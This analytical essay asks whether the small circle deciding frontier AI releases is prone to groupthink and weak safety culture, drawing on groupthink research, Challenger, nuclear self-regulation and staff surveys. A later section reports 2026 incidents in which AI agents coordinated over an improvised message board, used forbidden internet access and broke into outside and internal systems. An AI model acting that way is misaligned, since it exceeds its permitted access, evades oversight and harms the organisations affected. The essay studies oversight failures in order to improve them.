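Outsiders can rarely stop the release of a frontier model, so a lot depends on whether the insiders who decide would notice their own mistakes. A common worry is that they wouldn't, because people who work together under the same pressure and hear the same arguments may develop the same blind spots. The best-known version of this worry is groupthink, in which a cohesive group seeking agreement suppresses doubts and alternatives, though the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

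### Janis's theory

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, set out the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. He wanted to know how capable advisers had agreed to disastrous plans, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. For contrast, he studied two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Many of the people who managed the missile crisis had also approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, so a lack of talent could not explain the difference.

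Janis's main condition was cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. He thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not enough to cause it. The group also had to have faults in how it worked, such as isolation from outside experts, a leader who announces a preference early, no set procedure for weighing options, or members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. He thought stress increased the risk, especially when members saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

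Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and hold crude stereotypes of opponents. They keep their own doubts quiet, take silence for agreement, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Janis predicted that such a group would consider few options and objectives, ignore the risks of its preferred option, not reconsider rejected options, search poorly for information, favour facts that suit it, and make no plans for failure.

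A frontier developer, with its secrecy, rivals and like-minded technical staff, could easily be made to fit much of this description, but so could many other organisations, including successful ones. Janis also chose his cases knowing how they had ended.

### What later tests found

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tested Janis's theory of groupthink in 1979 by scoring public statements from leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than the other leaders did. The theory predicts that they would also disparage their opponents more, but they did not. In 1992 Tetlock and several colleagues used a standard set of descriptions to compare historians' accounts of decision-making groups. Faults in structure and procedure predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not.

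Experiments have had similar results. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave a problem to small teams, some made up of acquaintances and others of strangers. Teams with an open leader proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader pushed a view. Whether the members knew one another made no clear difference. In 1998 James Esser reviewed 25 years of case studies and experiments and found little support for cohesion as a cause of groupthink, and better support for the effect of a directive leader.

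Cohesion may still matter in some forms. A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues found that it tended to harm decisions when it came from members liking one another, and to help when it came from commitment to the task. In experiments, Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis found that cohesive groups did worse when their image was threatened, but improved when they had an excuse ready for failure. They concluded that such groups are protecting a flattering picture of themselves. Their 1998 review found little support for Janis's complete model.

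Seven co-founders, two of them siblings, have stayed together at Anthropic for five years, but on this evidence that is a weak reason to suspect groupthink. It would be more useful to know whether Dario Amodei gives his opinion first or last in release meetings, but outsiders don't know this.

### Centralised science

Research fields are larger and looser than the committees Janis studied, but they can also depend on a few people. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested whether this dependence makes a field's findings less reliable. They checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene against a large programme of automated experiments.

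The main comparison was limited to 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and concerned effects the automated experiments had found consistently. The study measured how much the papers behind each claim overlapped in authors, methods and references, and used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers were divided among the authors. Claims from centralised communities, in which a few people worked on many of the papers and used similar methods, replicated less often.

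The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for the claims with the most independent authors as for those with the least (95% interval 4.1 to 9.8). Independence of methods had almost the same effect. If the least independent claims replicated 50% of the time, an odds ratio of 6.3 would put the most independent ones at 86%.

Papers that shared an author agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Agreement among collaborators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

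The study can't establish that centralisation caused the failures. A strong, real effect is easy to find, so many separate teams may report a claim partly because it is true. The comparison also leaves out claims that appear in only one paper, which make up 89% of the total. Those are the closest match for many safety claims about frontier models, because often only the developer's own staff have tested the model.

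Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how the sudden loss of a dominant scientist affects a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, they followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. The timing of such a death has little to do with the state of the research, so the comparison works almost like an experiment.

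After a star scientist died, their collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield, but other scientists published 8.6% more. Many of them were new to the subfield, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long".

An increase of 8.6% is modest. It suggests that the stars' presence discouraged some good work, but it doesn't mean that the stars had been wrong. AI probably has higher barriers for newcomers, since a biologist with a new idea needs a grant while someone with a new way to train frontier models may need a data centre. A famous researcher who leaves an AI company usually joins or founds a competitor, so the departure removes less influence than a death does.

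### When less communication helps

If shared opinions are a problem, it might help if researchers talked to one another less. In 2007, the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman showed how this could work, using a model in which scientists choose between an old method that succeeds half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates their beliefs after seeing the results of the colleagues they are connected to.

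Suppose the new method's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. After k successes in n trials, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2k-n}$$

where the odds are those that the new method is the better one. Take five scientists who are each 60% confident in the new method, which really does succeed 55% of the time. Each tries it ten times. If they share everything, all five see the same 50 results, and 23 or fewer successes will persuade all of them to give up. The chance of that is 13%. Nobody then tests the new method again, so nobody discovers the mistake.

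If the five share nothing, each has about a 10% chance of giving up, but the chance that all five give up in the first round is about one in 90,000. Those who continue keep producing evidence, and a few connections are enough for that evidence to reach the others eventually. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities settled on the better method more often but took longer.

In 2017 Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that this result holds only in a small part of the model's range of settings, where the problem is hard because there are few scientists, few trials or little difference between the methods. If the new method in the example succeeds 70% of the time and ε is 0.2, the chance that five fully connected scientists give up in the first round falls to about 0.1%, so cutting their connections would mostly waste time.

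Frontier AI probably includes both kinds of problem. Developers can test quickly and cheaply whether a training method improves a model's score in mathematics. It is much harder to test whether a safety method would prevent a rare disaster, and an early consensus on that question is more likely to be wrong and to last. Secrecy between laboratories might help by keeping their approaches different, though it also prevents anyone else from checking their results.

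How influence is distributed matters as well as the number of connections. Danchev and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks of people made numerical estimates, and the group's accuracy tended to fall when a few central individuals dominated. Researchers could talk constantly without much harm if no one person's opinion carried too much weight.

### What AI executives write

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the most direct study of whether AI's leaders think alike. It defines an "AI executive elite" of 19 people: the chief executives and chief technology officers of Nvidia and the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market; the managing partners of four venture-capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic; and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The list deliberately leaves out chief scientists and has nobody from a Chinese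 developer.

Only seven of the 19 had written enough to qualify, so the analysis covers two texts by each of the seven, published between 2017 and 2025. Musk and Demis Hassabis are missing because neither had published a suitable text. Pérez-Urbina coded sentences as for or against an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, weighted the codes, and subtracted the "against" total from the "for" total.

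The scores varied widely. Two essays by the investor Marc Andreessen were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, while a 2023 text by Amodei on safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Pérez-Urbina concludes that the elite is not monolithic. But ten of the 14 texts described a nearly utopian future and treated technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress, and outright rejection of such ideas was extremely rare. So these executives disagree much more about the risks than about the value of the project, as one would expect of people who chose to spend their careers and money on it.

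Published essays are poor evidence about groupthink because they are written for an audience. Sam Altman's two texts, both from 2024, received quite different scores. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the occasion rather than a change of mind, and the same could be true of differences between authors. Two executives who argue in public might still share an unspoken assumption, or they might publish similar essays while disagreeing strongly in private. Industry-funded papers slightly favor citing one another, but this evidence has the same weakness.

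### Insiders and the public

Surveys can capture the views of many more people than essays can. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The two groups disagreed much less about what AI could already do.

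A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the samples. The staff survey had 1,334 respondents from all departments. The survey of adults had 10,980 respondents from an opt-in online panel, weighted to match the population. When the polling firm repeated the questions in September, the figure for adults had risen from 39% to 44%.

The adults could answer "don't know", which affects the comparison with staff. Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. For the Nobel question, counting them lowers the share of adults who expected such a discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know", so some of the 91% may have been unsure. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so probably only a minority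 of the staff responded, and they may have been the more enthusiastic ones.

The staff look more uniform than the public on this question. Two randomly chosen staff respondents would give the same answer 84% of the time, compared with 52% for two randomly chosen adults. These percentages are the HHI calculated for answers instead of companies. But a yes-or-no question can hide disagreement, because someone who expects the discovery in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2030 both answer yes.

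The gap is not limited to one company. In Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, the difference between a worried public and optimistic AI experts is "night and day". However, the two gaps concern different things, since someone can expect rapid progress and also fear it.

The first of three plausible reasons for such a gap is that insiders use the newest systems all day and may be better informed. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the adults said it cut the time for a task by three-quarters or more.

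Selection could produce the same gap even if employees learned nothing at work, because people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the most neglected risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company also screens every candidate with a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price.

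The third is conformity, where staff adopt their colleagues' view or hide their doubts. One finding suggests that conformity has limits. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar. If staff had adopted a company line about AI and the economy, the link would probably differ between the groups.

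A single survey can't separate these explanations, but Anthropic could do so fairly easily by asking new employees the same questions on their first day. Suppose 80% of them already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 93% of people who had been there for two years. Most of the gap with the public would then have existed before anyone was hired. The remaining 13 points could come from learning or conformity, and only the accuracy of people's forecasts would distinguish the two. If longer-serving staff made better forecasts about the next six months, they had learned something, but if they agreed more and forecast no better, conformity would be more likely.

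The company could measure conformity more directly by showing half of the staff their colleagues' average answer before asking for their own, then checking how much closer their answers are to that average than the other half's. It could also compare anonymous answers with signed ones. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, but an anonymous ballot might have shown less support.

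### Public disagreement

Some insiders have dissented publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic's own founders had left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

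Departures are ambiguous evidence of how much people inside a company disagree, though. They show that at least one person disagreed, but each one also removes a dissenter. If doubters regularly leave, a company can produce many famous critics while the people who remain think more alike each year.

Dissent from people who stay is more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, has put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he has also said the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. These statements are strong evidence that staff can speak openly about danger, but weaker evidence that they can oppose the company's strategy, because Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" in its prospectus. A better test would be a current employee who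 publicly called for the company to stop training larger models, or who thought the dangers were mostly imaginary.

The laboratories also disagree with one another. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of leading models, while Anthropic does not publish Claude's. Amodei wants development to slow, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies most of the laboratories, does not. Anthropic started a research programme in 2025 on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. That year, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued that such work is premature and could mislead people into thinking AI is conscious.

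These disputes are evidence against a single circle with one opinion. But some of the positions also serve the interests of the companies that hold them. A developer trying to catch up gains users by giving its weights away, and a chip maker has little reason to want less training. The laboratories also agree on some important points. For example, Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models and Anthropic's published rules both forbid models from resisting shutdown. The companies may agree out of conformity or simply because the rule is a good one.

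### Measuring the spread of opinion

A better test would compare the spread of forecasts within companies, between companies and outside them. Researchers would ask for numbers instead of yes or no, such as the year by which AI will do a certain task or the probability of a serious accident before a given date. For insiders, the total variance of the answers splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2=\sum_c w_c\,\sigma_c^2+\sum_c w_c\,(\mu_c-\mu)^2$$

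Here w is company c's share of the respondents, σ_c² is the variance among its staff, μ_c is its average answer and μ is the average for all insiders. The first part is disagreement within companies and the second is disagreement between them. If staff in each company differ with a standard deviation of three years, and the company averages differ with a standard deviation of one year, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Only a tenth of the disagreement would lie between companies, so we could predict little about a person's opinion from their employer.

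Insiders are best compared with outsiders who have similar expertise, such as academics and former employees. If those outsiders' answers had a standard deviation of eight years, their variance would be 64, more than six times the insiders'. But well-informed people should agree more than others, so a narrow spread alone is not a fault.

The fault to look for is shared error. Once enough short-term questions have been settled, researchers can calculate ρ, the average correlation between two people's forecasting errors. If everyone's errors vary by about the same amount, the effective number of independent opinions among n people is

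$$n_e=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the forecast errors of the 1,334 people in Anthropic's survey had a correlation of 0.1, together they would be about as informative as ten independent forecasters, and at 0.5 they would be as informative as two. Outside experts would need to answer the same questions for comparison, because an event that nobody expected makes everyone's errors correlate. If insiders at rival companies shared errors with one another much more than with those experts, this would be good support for the claim that they form one circle. If the correlation was high only among colleagues, each company would have its own blind spots, which the others might notice.

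Collecting the data would be practical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit would monitor these figures. They could also run a forecasting survey at every laboratory that lets them in, and employees might answer them more frankly than they would their employer.

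The survey would have to treat senior decision-makers separately, since a wide range of opinion among 5,000 employees is little help if the four people who approve a release all think the same. Four people can't be anonymous, and their forecasts might reveal the company's plans. They could write down their forecasts independently before each major release meeting and give them under seal to an evaluator, who would publish how much the forecasts differed a year later.

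## What concentration does to safety culture

The people who approve a release can hold varied opinions and still miss a danger because whoever noticed it never told them or no longer considered it one. How often this happens depends on an organisation's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how it treats hazards, warnings and dissent. Concentration could weaken or strengthen that culture. A small group may get used to a risk together, or a few companies that would all suffer from one accident may start to check on each other.

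### Rules and habits

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and, according to IAEA (1998), expanded on it in 1988 and 1991. IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) gives the standard definition: the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make it an overriding priority for safety issues to "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

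The advisers wanted companies to state who was responsible for what and to give safety enough staff and money, but they thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. They also expected every company to reply, "But this is what we do already." They therefore suggested asking about behaviour, such as whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker method is available, and whether punishments encourage people to hide mistakes.

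Habits can't replace rules, though. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* describes a later finding that the plant's operators made the reactor dangerously unstable without violating a number of vital operating principles, because nobody had ever stated them.

Edgar Schein, who studied organisational culture, looked for places where an organisation's behaviour contradicted its stated values, then asked what drove the behaviour. Schein (2014) gives the example of hospital doctors who still washed their hands too rarely after rules and persuasion campaigns. When someone sincerely asked them why, they complained about the inconvenience and lost time, which helped lead to the dispensers now on hospital walls. If an AI company's policy let any engineer halt a dangerous run and no engineer ever had, it would be worth asking the engineers why. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from earlier disasters,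 warns against treating culture as something a company can install, and instead describes it as what allows a junior operator to override a senior one when safety demands it.

### How well do the measures work?

Researchers mostly measure safety culture through staff surveys, incident reports, the time between a warning and a response, and the treatment of people who object. Surveys are the easiest method, but their results partly reflect past accidents. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted what staff thought about safety better than those opinions predicted injuries.

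Incident reports are an ambiguous measure of safety because their number depends on how willing people are to report errors as well as how many errors they make. Suppose one team makes 100 errors and reports 60% of them, while another makes 200 and reports 20%. The safer team files 60 reports and the more dangerous one files 40. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital nursing teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their members felt safer admitting them.

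The time from a warning to a response is harder to misread, but it can be measured only if somebody recorded the warning. The number of complaints is a weak measure of dissent by itself. It is more useful to know how many changed a decision and what happened to the people who made them.

None of these measures reliably predicts rare disasters. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, visiting executives were celebrating its seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that the causes of large accidents are mostly unrelated to those that workplace injury programmes address. A survey of the crew a few weeks before the explosion found the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, but 46% of respondents thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting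 danger.

Concentration makes it even harder to test the measures. With about 60 nuclear plants, a correlation of 0.25 between survey scores and later performance is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With five AI developers, the correlation would have to reach 0.88. The measures are therefore better for finding specific faults in a company than for forecasting which company will have a disaster.

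### Getting used to a risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket joint had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the usual explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule.

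Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, first saw heat damage to a seal in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but after studying it the engineers concluded there was enough margin and kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of damage easier to accept, even when it was worse. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The safe returns were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, because even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would return safely 38% of the time.

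The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and four Thiokol managers reversed it without giving the engineers a vote. The four coldest earlier flights had all shown seal damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones, but nobody made this comparison during the discussion. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

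Vaughan's account has the same weakness as Janis's work on groupthink, since she chose a case she knew had ended badly. Nor had everyone's standards drifted. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in writing six months before the accident that a seal failure could kill people, which suggests that pressure from managers mattered as well. But NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of treating foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and the investigators recognised the same pattern.

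### Checking on each other

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania damaged the reputation of every American operator. Within the year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe appalling safety practices before the accident and how INPO helped change them. The title refers to the operators' discovery that a mistake by any of them could ruin the rest.

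The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Its inspections are voluntary, yet Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls them "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

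INPO works mainly through peer pressure, but it also has stronger tools. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that operators must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. INPO can also turn to the government. In one case, it passed damaging information to the regulator, which led to the dismissal of two top executives at a plant's owner.

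The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since 1979, and Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because regulation also became stricter. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements that opposed new plants. There were also serious failures. Neither INPO nor the regulator prevented the one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only the thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

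Companies with a shared reputation can also protect it by hiding problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practices at both companies. Trout describes how other nuclear operators pressed them to settle before more came out.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

The shuttle engineers and the nuclear operators were both small groups under pressure, so size alone can't explain why safety slipped in one group and improved in the other. NASA and Thiokol both wanted the launch, and nobody independent of them had both the information and the power to stop it. The nuclear operators could lose their business through a competitor's mistake, and a regulator could shut them down.

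The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered whether oil companies could copy INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, it found that only 26 utilities owned all the American reactors, while the oil industry had many more companies, more varied technology, and executives who worried about revealing their techniques. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they are secretive, as oil companies are.

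| Condition | US nuclear operators after 1979 | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes | Yes |
| One accident would hurt everyone | Yes, as Three Mile Island showed | Probably, but no disaster has tested it |
| Shared financial liability | Yes, through federal law and a mutual insurer | No |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes, by withdrawing a licence | Partly |
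| Limited competition | Yes, most had local monopolies | No |
| Willingness to share methods | Mostly | Little |

Liability probably matters less than it seems. Trout notes that a 1975 law already made nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only afterwards. They began policing one another effectively only after they had lived through an accident and started paying premiums in advance. Trout suggests requiring the leading AI developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a company they jointly own, which could inspect them all. Trout works for an AI insurer, but it did not fund the research.

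The regulator is the most uncertain condition. ARI (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, officials have more power over releases in practice than their voluntary review gives them. But INPO's inspectors can warn an operator that it might lose its licence over a fault, whereas an AI developer's peers can't make a similar threat when nobody knows the criteria. A formal regulator doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. In the 1990s the watchdog group POGO complained that the nuclear regulator had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made.

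The clearest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers is competition. A utility with a local monopoly lost little by teaching another utility how to avoid a fault, while an AI developer could lose its lead by doing the same. New companies may also be reluctant to join a body like INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs was in INPO's programme for suppliers, although most would-be reactor developers are still years from generating electricity.

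Having fewer developers also lowers the chance that one of them releases a dangerous model by mistake. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous model and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five developers and 92% with fifty. Trout makes this argument without the numbers, to show why even well-meaning companies need to check one another. The argument holds only if the developers' errors are independent. If they shared a blind spot, having fewer of them would help much less.

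### What the 2026 incidents show about the companies

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they improvised a message board and later broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give enough dates to measure the company's response.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
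|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing that made the significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage and a break-in with administrator-level access | Took the affected service offline and fixed several faults; tests resumed on 7 July |
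| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

About eight weeks passed between the first sign and the decision to stop the tests. The June decision looks most like normalisation, because hacking seems unremarkable in a test of hacking. But leaders can't get used to a risk that nobody has explained to them, and the other delays look more like the failure to tell senior NASA officials about the engineers' objection. Concentration can make such failures more likely. If a warning has to pass through three people to reach the few who decide, and each passes it on 80% of the time, it arrives about half the time.

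Delays of hours also mattered. By the time staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, agents had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this rule had applied to the 19 July alert, staff would have paused the activity two hours before the agents read 956 internal secrets. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop or restart a run.

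Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. It paused one kind of training on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, at significant cost. The IAEA's advisers treated similar delays, in which a plant stays shut for safety reasons, as a sign that managers mean what they say. According to Platformer, OpenAI also did not have to publish so much detail.

Outsiders haven't examined the missed warnings, however. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had set for the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The warnings in May and June and the response on 19 July fell outside that period. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of the worst incidents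 and has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and identified the three incidents by the second. But the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

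Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, from January, that nobody had noticed until August (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). It started looking only after a competitor's accident, though it then responded quickly.

This is modest evidence that AI developers can learn from one another's accidents as nuclear operators do. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report and urged other laboratories to search their records. It also listed several reasons why its incidents were different from OpenAI's, as a company would if it hoped to keep its reputation separate. Neither company inspected the other.

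All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. When only a few suppliers build tests, one supplier's mistake can therefore affect many tests, or several developers if they use the same supplier.

### Ratings, surveys and whistleblowing

Independent ratings of AI developers mostly assess documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for a strong risk culture because its safety framework mentions making risk-aware practices part of daily work. A company could earn that score by adding a sentence to its framework. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety index, which covers more than frameworks, gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

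Staff may have good reasons not to trust a whistleblowing policy. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Several employees of frontier developers have since criticised their companies in public, and California's law now protects some of those who report a danger. But the companies don't seem to publish how many concerns staff raise internally, or what comes of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI staff to have the same protection as Toyota's factory workers, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished.

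No frontier developer appears to have published a staff survey on safety culture. Anthropic's 2026 survey asked staff what they expected from AI, but not whether they would feel safe stopping a test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits modelled on the IAEA's visits to nuclear sites, which examine staff attitudes, understanding of risk, communication and resource allocation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would have auditors check whether a company looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

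### What an outsider could collect each year

An auditor or regulator could collect the following figures from every developer. The figures would need common definitions, because Pistillo and colleagues found that each company now reports on its use of AI agents with its own measures. They also need to be read together. For example, a company that searches fewer records will find fewer incidents and could look safer.

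| Indicator | Worrying result | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first sign of a serious incident to containment | Weeks, or longer than the year before | Start the clock when a manager understands the problem, not when someone first sees it |
| Age of incidents when discovered, with the number of records searched | Months, especially if outsiders found them | Avoid searching old records |
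| Near misses per million agent runs | A sudden fall with no clear cause | Narrow the definition, or add trivial cases to look open |
| Anonymous staff survey by an outside body, with the response rate | Few people would stop a run on their own judgement | Coach staff, or leave out contractors |
| Safety objections, the share that changed a decision, and how many objectors left within a year | No changed decisions, or many departures | Relabel objections as ordinary feedback |
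| Time to stop a run in an unannounced drill | Staff don't know who may stop it | Warn the people on duty |
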